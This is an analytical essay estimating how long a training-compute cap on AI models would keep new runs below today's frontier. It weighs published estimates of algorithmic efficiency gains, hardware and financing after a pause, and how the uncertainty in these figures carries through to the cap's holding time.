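AI Impacts describes two extreme outcomes of a pause. Companies might return at once to the curve they would have followed without it, or they might resume progress at their old rate, so that a two-year pause delays new capabilities by two years. The group thinks the answer is somewhere in between but doesn't know where. Hardware, money and engineering could each hold companies back.

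The hardware for the first step already exists. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, running at half speed, could have performed about 6.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, and the half that it used for research and development could have performed 3.4 × 10^27 (own arithmetic). That is more than an uncapped developer needs in the example above. Larger steps would require construction. Epoch AI estimates that companies can rent chips for a run of about 10^24 FLOP almost immediately and buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year. It estimates that building a data center takes one to two years, a very large one with its own power plant two to three years, and a new chip factory four to five years.

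Hardware would therefore hold companies back mainly if they had stopped building data centers during the cap. They would have less reason to build, but the five largest AI developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and much of that went to running finished models. A cap on training would leave that demand in place. Chips would also keep getting cheaper. Their performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and after four years at that rate the same budget would buy nearly five times as much compute (own arithmetic). Something similar happened on a small scale around 2025, when companies kept building data centers while the training compute of their best models grew slowly. Epoch AI said that growth in training compute "could come back with a vengeance".

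It is harder to judge whether companies could raise the money. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and attracts investors, and a cap would weaken that loop. Investors also prefer to commit in stages so they can see what each stage earns. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise seven trillion dollars for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers did not take the figure seriously. More recently, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. But Anthropic was releasing better models and its revenue was rising extraordinarily fast, and a company might not raise money as easily after four years under a cap. A return to 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be affordable in any case, since Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost about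 500 million dollars.

I think the engineering objection is the most serious one for runs well beyond today's largest. AI Impacts points out that a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the company had done one of 10^27 a year earlier, though it cannot say how much better. When OpenAI developed GPT-5, it had the chips to train a model the size of GPT-4.5 and had promising new post-training methods. But according to Epoch AI, it could not yet use those methods at that scale because it lacked the data and the time for experiments. Companies coming out of a cap would have four years of methods that they had tested only in small runs. They would have done runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP before, though, so the objection is weaker for a return to the old maximum than for larger runs.

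History gives some support for expecting little catching up after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* looks for overhang, meaning cases in which progress stopped and then made up the lost ground. The clearest example it finds is the land speed record. Nobody broke the record between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Drivers then improved it extremely quickly for two years, but did not quite reach the earlier trend before progress stopped again. The post concludes that overhang is uncommon. A reader of AI Impacts' blog objected that most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas AI may depend mostly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper. I think the objection is right, so the historical record is a weak guide to the effects of a cap on training.

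Altman argued in 2023 that the risk of an overhang was a reason to develop AI quickly. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that nobody knows how to make AI systems care about what their designers want, and that building them sooner does not solve this. It adds that Altman then rushed to build far more hardware. Even in the fast case in the table, a cap lifted after four years delays the capability by 3.4 years, so an overhang reduces the cap's effect but does not eliminate it.

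Governments could avoid much of the jump by raising the cap in steps. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP and rose fivefold each year would take 3.9 years to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP (own arithmetic). Companies would have to scale up gradually over that time, even if they had the chips, money and skill to go faster. AI Impacts recommends that anyone proposing a cap decide in advance when it will end and what will replace it, and suggests a gradually rising cap or safety audits of large training runs.

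## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Published estimates of the efficiency multiplier run from about 1.6× a year to nearly 60×. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would hold for 13 years at 1.6× a year, and for a year and a half at 57× (own arithmetic). The estimates differ partly because data are thin and partly because researchers measured different things. Studies vary in the size of the models they track, in whether they count errors in predicting text or correct answers on tests, and in whether they follow the best models of each year or the models that match an old one with the least compute. Estimates of this last kind, catch-up progress, matter most for the early years of a cap set below the frontier.

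### Two ways to measure the fall

To estimate the multiplier, researchers need to know when each model came out, how much compute its training took and how capable it is. They usually judge capability by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

One method is to pick a score, list the models that reached it in order of release, and keep only those that used less compute than every earlier one. On a graph of compute, in orders of magnitude, against time, the slope of a line fitted through these models gives the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. This method requires no theory of how compute produces capability. But few models set records, so one unusual pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold reduction every month would compound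 to 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

The other method is to write an equation that relates capability to compute and time, then fit it to many models at once. This makes use of models that never set a record, but the estimate depends on choosing the right equation. The researcher also has to separate the effects of better methods and more compute, which increased together. If a 2025 model beats a 2023 model and took ten times the compute, comparing the two isn't enough to determine how much of the improvement came from better methods.

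### Where the 3× figure comes from

The usual figure of 3× a year comes from a 2024 paper by Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho and several coauthors, which studied language models from 2012 to 2023. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho gives the figure a 95% confidence interval of 1.5× to 64×. The interval is wider than in the original paper because he recalculated it with newer data.

The paper covers only pre-training, and its data end before the first reasoning models, so it is best read as a historical estimate for one part of training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) still relies on it, using 3× a year to calculate whether AI research could speed itself up, although it lists newer estimates of up to 10×.

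Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, and two coauthors made another statistical estimate in 2025. Epoch AI reports it as 3× a year, with an interval of 2× to 40×, and says it is mostly about pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill, report it as 3.5× a year and say it covers all of training.

### Putting models and tests on one scale

Benchmarks go out of date within a year or two because models soon answer nearly every question correctly, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It assumes that a model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and that the score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

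They then related a model's capability, A, to its training compute, F:

A = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reduce F and still reach the same A. Solving for the reduction gives

efficiency multiplier = e^(Δb / k)

To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, the researchers estimated k from models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same algorithms and data. Three families of four models each, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the best models of each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The multiplier is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

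Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it change the multiplier a lot. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a multiplier of 4×, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20×. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also tried several variants, which are compared in the table.

| Variant in Ho and colleagues | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
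| Main method, most capable models of each date | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Main method, models with the best methods of each date | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Main method, with distilled models included | 5× | 2× to 40× |
| One k fitted to all models, most capable of each date | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| One k fitted to all models, best methods of each date | 3.5× | 2.6× to 4.8× |
| Regression on compute and release date together | 20× | 7× to 40× |
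| Lines through the cheapest models | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× |

Distilled models are small models that developers train on the output of larger ones.

The two estimates that use one k for all models are probably too low. Later models had both more compute and better methods, so fitting a single slope attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. That makes k too large and the multiplier too small. The same two causes are also hard to separate in the regression. For the last row, the researchers divided the models into ten overlapping bands of capability and fitted a line in each. Two bands gave 300× or more and two gave 2×, so the researchers trust this method less than their main one.

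### Can a model treat all laboratories as equal?

Whitfill has raised a serious objection to the statistical approach. Epoch AI reports it in connection with an earlier paper by Ho, whose equation makes the quality of methods depend only on the date. This implies that all laboratories are equally good at any given moment, which is plainly false. If the early models in a dataset came mostly from weak laboratories and the later ones from strong laboratories, the equation would count the difference between laboratories as progress over time. If the order were reversed, it would miss real progress.

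The bias could therefore go either way, and Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". If the estimate was 3× a year, growth nine times slower in orders of magnitude would be about 1.13× a year (own arithmetic).

Direct comparisons make a rate as low as 1.13× a year hard to believe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as its 2020 model GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Five years of improvement at 1.13× a year would have been equivalent to less than a doubling of compute (own arithmetic). Epoch AI infers from the scores of OpenAI's models at different amounts of compute that methods improved by 2× to 5× a year.

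A trend line through the models that needed the least compute to reach a given capability doesn't require laboratories to be equally efficient, because the researcher picks those models regardless of who made them. But if an inefficient laboratory trained the first model on the line, progress over the next few models will seem very fast. That possibility was central to the dispute over the highest of the recent estimates.

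### Lines that begin with Grok 3

Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, made that estimate at the end of 2025. He took compute figures from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. He fitted a line for each score of 5, 10, 15 and so on. At a score of 40, for example, six models set successive records for least compute between January and September 2025, and the requirement fell by 16.5× a year.

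The slowest line fell at 2.1× a year and the fastest at about 30,000×, with a median of 16×. Scher also averaged the rates in orders of magnitude, giving more weight to scores at which many models had set records and less to the lowest scores, and got 57×. After considering other evidence, he settled on 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

The weighted average depends heavily on two lines: the one at a score of 45, which begins with Grok 3 and falls 30,000× a year, and the one at 25, which begins with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and falls 210× a year. Without the line at 45, the average drops from 57× to 25×. Without both lines, it is 17×, almost the same as the median (own arithmetic).

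A reader of Scher's analysis had suspected that xAI and Meta used enormous amounts of compute on these two models to make up for poor methods, so anyone who matched them later would look remarkably efficient. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, reached the same band of scores about a week after Grok 3 with much less compute. The reader wanted separate rates for catching up with wasteful models and with efficient ones.

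Scher replied with a leave-one-out test. He removed one record-setting model at a time, recalculated which models held the record, and refitted the line. Without Grok 3, the line at 45 still fell by 3.5 orders of magnitude a year. When he removed both suspect models from the whole dataset, the average was 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The reader accepted that the two models did not drive the overall result but preferred the median, because dropping them still changed the average noticeably.

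The same test shows that some of the other lines are fragile. The line at a score of 10 is based on three models. It falls by 1.8 orders of magnitude a year, but removing one model can change that figure to as little as 0.06 or as much as 7. Errors in the compute figures also tend to push the estimate up, because a model whose compute is underestimated is likely to be wrongly counted as a record. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year, before he corrected the figures for two models.

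Scher's lines for scores of 30 and above also cover less than nine months, so their yearly rates are extrapolations. The longest lines begin with GPT-4 in March 2023. Most of these start with too high a compute figure, because weaker models that are missing from the data had probably reached the lowest scores earlier with less compute. The line for a score of 20 avoids this problem because GPT-4 was probably the first model to pass that score. Eight models set successive records for the least compute needed to reach it up to July 2025, and the line falls at 8.6× a year. Leaving out any one of the eight gives a rate between 8× and 33×. This line is the most trustworthy of Scher's, and it fits a rate near 10× a year better than one near 60×.

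Scher disagrees with Ho and colleagues about which method deserves more trust. Ho and colleagues put the Rosetta Stone paper's line-based estimates in an appendix because they rest on so few models. Scher answers that the paper's main method depends on a value of k taken from only 12 models. He also sees no reason to exclude distilled models from estimates of catch-up progress, as the paper's main analysis does, because developers who want to match an old model will use whatever models exist to help them. Including distilled models changed the paper's estimate from 6× to 5×, so this choice matters less than the choice of method.

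### Tuning to the tests and uncounted compute

Developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks without making it much better at anything else. This inflates the multiplier only if newer models are tuned more closely to the benchmarks than older ones, since an equal boost to every model would leave the trend unchanged. The reader who criticised Scher thought newer models probably are tuned more closely.

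To look for signs of tuning, Ho and colleagues compared each model's estimated capability on nine recent benchmarks that major laboratories report with its capability on ten that they do not. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference small enough to be chance. If the difference is real, it equals the gain from about twice the compute (own arithmetic). A one-time gain of that size would hardly change the rates in Scher's longer lines, but it would matter in a line that covers only a few months.

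The choice of benchmarks can favour new models even without deliberate tuning. The index Scher used includes tasks that require operating software tools, which almost nobody trained models to do in 2023, so GPT-4 looks weaker on this index than it did on the tests of its time. The newer tests are still the right ones for estimating when a capped run could do the work people care about now.

Most public compute figures leave out post-training, which understates the compute used for recent models and makes the multiplier too high. Scher believes post-training added less than 10% to the compute of the vast majority of models in his data, though he names Grok 4 as an exception. If post-training had instead doubled the compute of the models at the end of a one-year trend line, a measured multiplier of 16× would fall to 8× (own arithmetic).

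The 2024 paper has the opposite problem, because it leaves out improvements from post-training. According to Epoch AI, training the early reasoning models to work through problems raised their scores on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have. There isn't enough public data to turn such results into a reliable yearly rate. Ho's own guess, which includes post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He warns that his guess might change from one day to the next.

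Scher's lines also omit closed models for which he had no good compute figure. For example, OpenAI's o1 reached about the level of Grok 3 before Grok 3 came out, and plausibly used less compute. Cunningham and colleagues say the main weakness in the data is that compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain, and they ask companies to publish their compute figures.

### Two Qwen models

Scher checked his result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion pieces of text. Its training took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, counting six operations per parameter per piece of text and adding 10% for post-training. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each piece of text, which brought its training compute down to about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

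The newer model needed an eleventh of the compute and did better on the benchmarks. An elevenfold saving in seven and a half months is a rate of more than 45× a year (own arithmetic), ignoring the newer model's higher scores. This fits Scher's highest estimate of 57× a year, at which the same saving would take 7.1 months. Under MIRI's cap, a capability that had taken more than eight times the permitted compute became legal to reproduce in under eight months.

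Some of the newer model's advantage came from its reasoning. When Scher ran the comparison without post-training, the two models were about equal. But the newer, smaller one had still used far less compute, so reasoning cannot explain the whole saving. The newer model also produced about 60 million pieces of text to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimates that running it cost about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model, and a cap on training does not limit that expense.

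One pair of models is weak evidence for a general rate, especially since Scher chose two that were both close to the most efficient of their time. But the comparison makes a rate as low as 3× a year look implausible for catch-up progress in this period, because an elevenfold saving would have taken 2.2 years at that rate (own arithmetic).

### Training GPT-2 again

Estimates based on small models are much lower. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019, and enthusiasts have kept finding ways to train equivalent models with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues write that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's error in predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year (own calculation). The factor of 700 appears in a footnote that cites no source.

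Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives a similar figure for cost (quoted in Willison, 2026). GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, when OpenAI used 32 of Google's chips for a week. Karpathy can now train a model in about three hours, for $73, that scores slightly higher on a set of 22 tests. The cost has fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5× a year.

Part of that saving came from cheaper hardware, which makes no difference under a cap on FLOP. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, the price of an operation fell roughly tenfold between 2019 and 2024. Dividing Karpathy's 600 by ten leaves a factor of 60, or 1.8× a year (own arithmetic). The 700-fold figure may also include some hardware progress, because training time depends on the chips, though Cunningham and colleagues attribute it all to algorithms.

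The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides cleaner data. Contestants try to minimize the time it takes to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed level of error, using the same dataset and eight H100s. They have cut the training time from 45 minutes in 2024 to less than three minutes. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that nearly all of the speed-up came from using fewer operations. Measured from GPT-2 itself, the saving in operations is about 30-fold over seven years, or 1.6× a year. Better data and better use of data would raise it to about 300-fold, or 2.2× a year.

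These figures are poor estimates for a run at MIRI's cap, which would be around a million times larger than those in the contest. Contestants aren't allowed to change the data or add post-training, and some of their tricks probably work only on small models. Some improvements save more compute in large runs than in small ones, and the contest would miss them. But the contest's records document every step, so they are good evidence that methods keep improving even when the size of the model and its data are fixed.

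### How much of the progress is better data?

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If methods improved 10× a year, training would have become about a million times more efficient in that time. Yet Epoch AI observes that the two models have broadly similar designs. Either the rate is lower than 10× a year or much of the progress came from something other than model design.

Beren Millidge, whose argument Epoch AI summarises, thinks most of the fall came from better data. Developers used to train on web text collected with little selection. They now filter out poor material, choose the mixture of subjects carefully and have existing models write new text for the tasks they care about. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than a billion dollars by August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments in which models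 learn by trial and reward.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* disputes that most progress comes from improvements in data. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning with fewer than 30 billion tokens, where OpenAI had probably used about 100 billion. For the smallest GPT-2, he needed about a tenth as much text. But OpenAI had trained on the same text many times and had probably chosen a poor balance between model size and amount of text, so using the old data more sensibly would have achieved part of the saving. The post attributes a factor of 2 to 4 over the period to data quality itself.

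The post also warns that Karpathy's dataset may resemble the test he used. It treats Millidge's view as more plausible for specialised benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That seems right, since data that closely match a task can help a lot with that task and very little with others. The post's evidence comes from pre-training a 2019 model, whereas much of the spending Millidge points to is recent and goes to post-training.

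Epoch AI concludes that better data was important but doesn't fully account for the measured progress. Some studies try to exclude models trained on other models' output and still find rapid progress. Recent gains have come without much growth in training compute, which Ho finds easier to explain by better data than by methods that depend on larger runs.

If Millidge is right that data is the main source of progress, developers could keep improving models by buying, filtering and generating data without exceeding a cap. Restrictions on research into algorithms would also miss much of this work unless they covered data. It is unclear how long the gains would continue. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of pre-training data gives a one-time boost, but that developers can keep producing more post-training data and may be able to automate that work.

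### A forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least compute used to train a model with a score of 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. His 80% interval ran from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The reader who had criticised his method forecast 3 × 10^23 FLOP (80% interval 6 × 10^22 to 10^24), a 12.7-fold reduction in a year. The two forecasts were much closer than one would expect from the argument, and the reader agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress. But the reader expected this measure to exaggerate catch-up progress, so their estimate of the underlying rate would be lower than 12.7×.

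Neither forecast can be scored as written, because Artificial Analysis has since changed the index. It moved to version 4.3 in September 2026. At the end of that month, the highest score on the new version was 58, by Claude Opus 5.5, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had passed 65 on the old version a year earlier. Scoring the forecasts would require running the 2025 version on the small models of 2026 and estimating how much compute each took to train.

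Even then, Scher's interval would be too wide to rule out slow progress. If progress were 3× a year, the qualifying model that needed the least compute would have taken 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is inside his range and just outside the reader's (own arithmetic). The two central forecasts, which are more informative for a cap, both imply that by September 2026 a developer could have matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with less than a third of the compute that MIRI's draft allows.

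### Which estimates suit a cap below the frontier?

The line-based estimates fit best while capped developers are reproducing models that already exist, because they measure that same activity. The median is 10× a year in Ho and colleagues' estimates and 16× in Scher's. Scher's longest reliable line gives about 9×, and the Qwen pair gives a faster rate than any of these. A central range of 10× to 20× is reasonable. MIRI's cap would then hold against a new run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for 2.7 years at 10× and 2.1 years at 20×. The 3× figure leaves out post-training and covers nothing after 2023, so it is better as a cautious lower case than as a central estimate. Scher's 57× depends too much on two lines to be the main estimate.

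The multiplier and the gap also have to come from comparable models. Grok 4 used 500 times the compute that MIRI's cap allows, while GPT-5 used about a fifth as much as Grok 4, or about 100 times the cap. Starting from GPT-5, a capped run would close the gap in 2.0 years instead of 2.7 at 10× a year, and in 4.2 years instead of 5.7 at 3× (own arithmetic). Scher's fastest lines include the quick savings that follow a wasteful model, so they go with the larger gap. A slower rate measured from efficient models goes with the smaller gap, and combining it with Grok 4's compute would overstate how long the cap holds.

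All the line-based estimates come from models well below today's best, so using them to estimate the compute needed to match Grok 4 or its successors is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues' 6× estimate is a better starting point for frontier progress because it follows the most capable models at each date. However, it comes from years when companies were free to make their training runs larger.

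## How wide is the range once the uncertainty is carried through?

If algorithms become 10× more efficient each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP holds for 2.7 years before a run under the cap can match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP using today's algorithms. But nobody knows the rate of improvement to within a factor of ten.

Two researchers have given overall guesses with probabilities attached, which lets us calculate how likely each holding time is. Ho's guess, from his review for Epoch AI, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Scher's is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

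Ho's interval runs from 0.3 to 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, with his central guess of 1.0 exactly in the middle. A normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.55 reproduces it. Scher's interval runs from 0.3 to 2.3 around a central guess of 1.3, so a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.78 fits it.

A faster rate always means a shorter holding time, so we can put the ends of the interval directly into the formula. On Ho's guess, there is a 10% chance that the rate exceeds 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, and so a 10% chance that the cap holds for less than 2.7 / 1.7, or 1.6 years. At the slow end, a rate of 0.3 gives 2.7 / 0.3, or 9.0 years. In the table, a rate of zero or below means the cap holds forever (own arithmetic).

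| Cap of 10^24 FLOP, gap of 500 | Ho: 10× (2× to 50×) | Scher: 20× (2× to 200×) |
|---|---|---|
| Median holding time | 2.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 80% range | 1.6 to 9.0 years | 1.2 to 9.0 years |
| Chance it fails within one year | 0.1% | 4% |
| Chance it fails within two years | 26% | 48% |
| Chance it holds more than five years | 20% | 16% |
| Chance it holds more than ten years | 9% | 9% |

Five years is a useful yardstick because at least one detailed plan calls for a pause of that length. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. The plan relies on audits of data centers and open research as well as limits on training. A fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would have only about a one-in-five chance of keeping new training runs below today's frontier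 for five years.

These percentages are only as reliable as the two guesses behind them. They also assume that the rate is unknown but the same every year. If each year's rate were instead drawn independently from Ho's distribution around 10×, fast and slow years would partly cancel out, and the chance of the cap holding for more than five years would fall from 20% to 3% (own arithmetic). The constant rate is the better assumption because Ho's interval is wide mainly due to poor data, and errors in past measurements don't cancel out as more years pass.

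### Why the slow end stretches so far

Ho's range reaches 1.1 years below its median and 6.3 years above it, although the interval for the rate is symmetric, because the holding time is the gap divided by the rate. Raising the rate from 1.0 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year shortens the holding time by 0.9 years, while lowering it by the same amount, to 0.5, lengthens the holding time by 2.7 years.

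The holding time is most sensitive to the multiplier when progress is slow. Raising the multiplier from 2× to 2.5× a year shortens the holding time by 2.2 years, while the same 25% increase from 40× to 50× shortens it by only five weeks (own arithmetic). Whether progress is 2× or 3× a year therefore matters far more for the cap than whether it is 40× or 50×.

Scher's faster guess doesn't change the upper end of the range. Both intervals start at 2×, so by the same arithmetic the cap has a 10% chance of lasting nine years or more under either one.

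### Why there is no sensible average

The holding time has no average, because the normal distribution for the rate of progress includes zero and negative values, which make up about 3% of it in Ho's case and 5% in Scher's. At zero progress, the cap holds forever. At a negative rate, the formula gives a negative number of years, which makes no sense, since a capped run would fall further behind if methods got worse.

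Leaving out those cases doesn't help, because rates just above zero are unlikely but give enormous holding times. The rate has about a 1-in-800 chance of being between 0.001 and 0.01 orders of magnitude a year, which would make the cap hold for between 270 and 2,700 years. That range adds about ten months to the average. The range from 0.0001 to 0.001 is a tenth as likely but gives holding times ten times as long, so it also adds about ten months, as does each successive tenfold step toward zero, without end. In a simulation with a thousand random draws, a single draw of 0.001 would raise the average by 2.7 years, as much as the whole median (own arithmetic).

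A log-normal distribution for the rate of efficiency progress can avoid the problem. The logarithm of the rate then follows a bell curve, so the rate itself can never reach zero. Tadepalli (2026) uses this distribution in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which studies whether AI systems doing AI research could keep speeding up progress with no additional chips. His central rate is about 2.5× a year, but it mainly describes the compute needed to run models, so it can't replace the figures for training.

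A log-normal distribution with the same 80% interval as Ho's gives a finite average of 4.7 years. It also moves the median holding time to 3.8 years, because its median rate is 5.2× a year instead of 10×, and raises the chance of the cap lasting more than five years from 20% to 34% (own arithmetic). The normal distribution is closer to what Ho wrote, since it keeps his central guess, but the 20% is only approximate because it depends on the choice of distribution. The average is even less reliable, since it can be finite or infinite depending on the shape of the curve near zero, where nobody has useful data.

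It is better to report the median, the 80% range and the chance that the cap lasts until a date that matters. One extremely slow case can't distort these, because it counts only as one more case in which the cap holds for a long time.

### How much does the gap matter?

The calculation so far has treated the gap as exactly 500, but the gap is uncertain, partly because the size of today's largest run is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels each estimate of training compute "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", which means it should be accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30 respectively. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, these ranges are 90% confidence intervals, so they can be combined with the intervals for the rate.

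If the figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP were accurate only to within a factor of 10, the 80% range under Ho's interval for the rate would widen from 1.6–9.0 years to 1.4–9.1, and the chance of the cap holding for more than five years would rise from 20% to 21% (own arithmetic). These changes are small because a factor of 10 is one order of magnitude on a gap of 2.7 orders, while the rate could plausibly be less than a third of its central value.

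Compute estimates are sometimes off by several-fold. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, it estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which had taken 1.0 × 10^24. An inspector relying on scores would have accused the developer of exceeding MIRI's cap more than fourfold when the run had only just reached it. An overestimate of that size adds about eight months to the holding time if algorithms improve 10× a year (own arithmetic).

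The compute a dangerous system would need is far more uncertain than the size of any existing run. If such a system needs 5 × 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, a hundred times the largest known run, the gap is 4.7 orders of magnitude instead of 2.7. The cap then holds about 1.7 times as long, which is 15.6 years if algorithms improve 2× a year, 4.7 years at 10× and 2.8 years at 50×. Uncertainty about the rate has a larger effect, since the holding time differs by a factor of 5.6 between the two ends of Ho's interval (own arithmetic).

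The table shows how much each source of uncertainty contributes. It assumes an 80% chance that the dangerous system needs between 5 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP, with 5 × 10^28 in the middle. That range is illustrative, because there is no good evidence for any particular range (own arithmetic).

| What is uncertain | Median holding time | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Only the gap, with the rate fixed at 10× | 4.7 years | 2.7 to 6.7 years |
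| Only the rate, with the gap fixed at 4.7 orders of magnitude | 4.7 years | 2.8 to 15.6 years |
| Both | 4.7 years | 2.2 to 16.2 years |

Even when the compute requirement is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, most of the spread in how long the cap would hold comes from uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress. For capabilities beyond today's frontier, the true spread is probably wider than the table shows, because the rate then depends on progress at the frontier, while the intervals come mostly from evidence about catching up to existing capabilities.

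Tadepalli finds a similar imbalance for a different question. He ran 200,000 simulations and calculated how much of the uncertainty about the outcome would disappear, on average, if some of the inputs were known exactly. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45%, and knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24%. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. His model doesn't include a compute cap, so these percentages don't apply to how long a cap would hold.

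The gap can matter more than the rate in two situations. The first is a cap close to the frontier. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the gap to a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 0.7 orders of magnitude. If the size of that run is uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction, the holding time varies by a factor of 5.3, nearly as much as across Ho's whole interval for the rate. If the run was ten times smaller than estimated, it was already below the cap (own arithmetic).

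The gap also contributes more uncertainty than the rate for someone who thinks danger could begin either at today's frontier or very far above it. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of AI automation, assumes that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all human work, takes 10^36.5 FLOP to train. Its range is 10^33 to 10^41, and the model's documentation calls the figure highly uncertain. Those requirements are 9 to 17 orders of magnitude above a cap of 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms improve 10× a year, the cap would hold for 9 to 17 years, compared with 2.7 years for matching today's largest run (own arithmetic). The longest of these times is 6.3 times the shortest, a slightly wider spread than the rate produces.

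These long holding times deserve little confidence. The figure of 10^36.5 comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who compared AI training with the human brain and with evolution. If it describes the methods of 2020, progress since then has already lowered the requirement. Six years of progress at 10× a year would have lowered it to 10^30.5, and the cap would hold for another 6.5 years. At 3× a year, the requirement would still be about 10^33.6, and the cap would hold for another 20 years (own arithmetic). The faster rate shortens the holding time both because it has already closed more of the gap and because it will close the rest sooner.

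### Should governments plan on the median or the short end?

By Ho's guess, a government that plans for the cap to hold for 2.7 years has an even chance of being too late. If algorithmic progress is 50× a year, capped runs will match today's largest model 13 months earlier than the government expects (own arithmetic).

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) presents MIRI's case for caution. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it afterwards. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch very small clusters, and no one knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted. There are also no clear signs of when a point of no return is approaching. A government can loosen a cap it tightened too early, but if it tightens the cap too late, the model it wanted to prevent may already exist.

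That asymmetry is a strong argument for the short end of the range, but Barnett understates how long a low cap would last. He writes that governments would probably need to restrict research to hold back progress for more than "a few months". Even at 60× a year, the fastest rate he cites, MIRI's cap would keep new runs below today's largest for a year and a half. At that rate, a few months is about right for a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

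The case for using the median is that planning for worse outcomes has drawbacks. On Ho's guess, a government that wants to keep new runs below today's frontier for five years would have to set the cap at 5 × 10^21 FLOP for an even chance of success, and at 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP for a 90% chance (own arithmetic). No government could enforce the lower cap. If officials repeatedly warn that a cap is about to fail and are usually wrong, they may also lose the support they need to tighten it when a warning is right.

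A government relying on some official figures would expect even more time than the median. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a rate of roughly 2× to 6× a year, which would give MIRI's cap 3.5 to 9.0 years (own arithmetic). That study predates the rapid catch-up progress of 2025, so planning on that range alone would be unwise.

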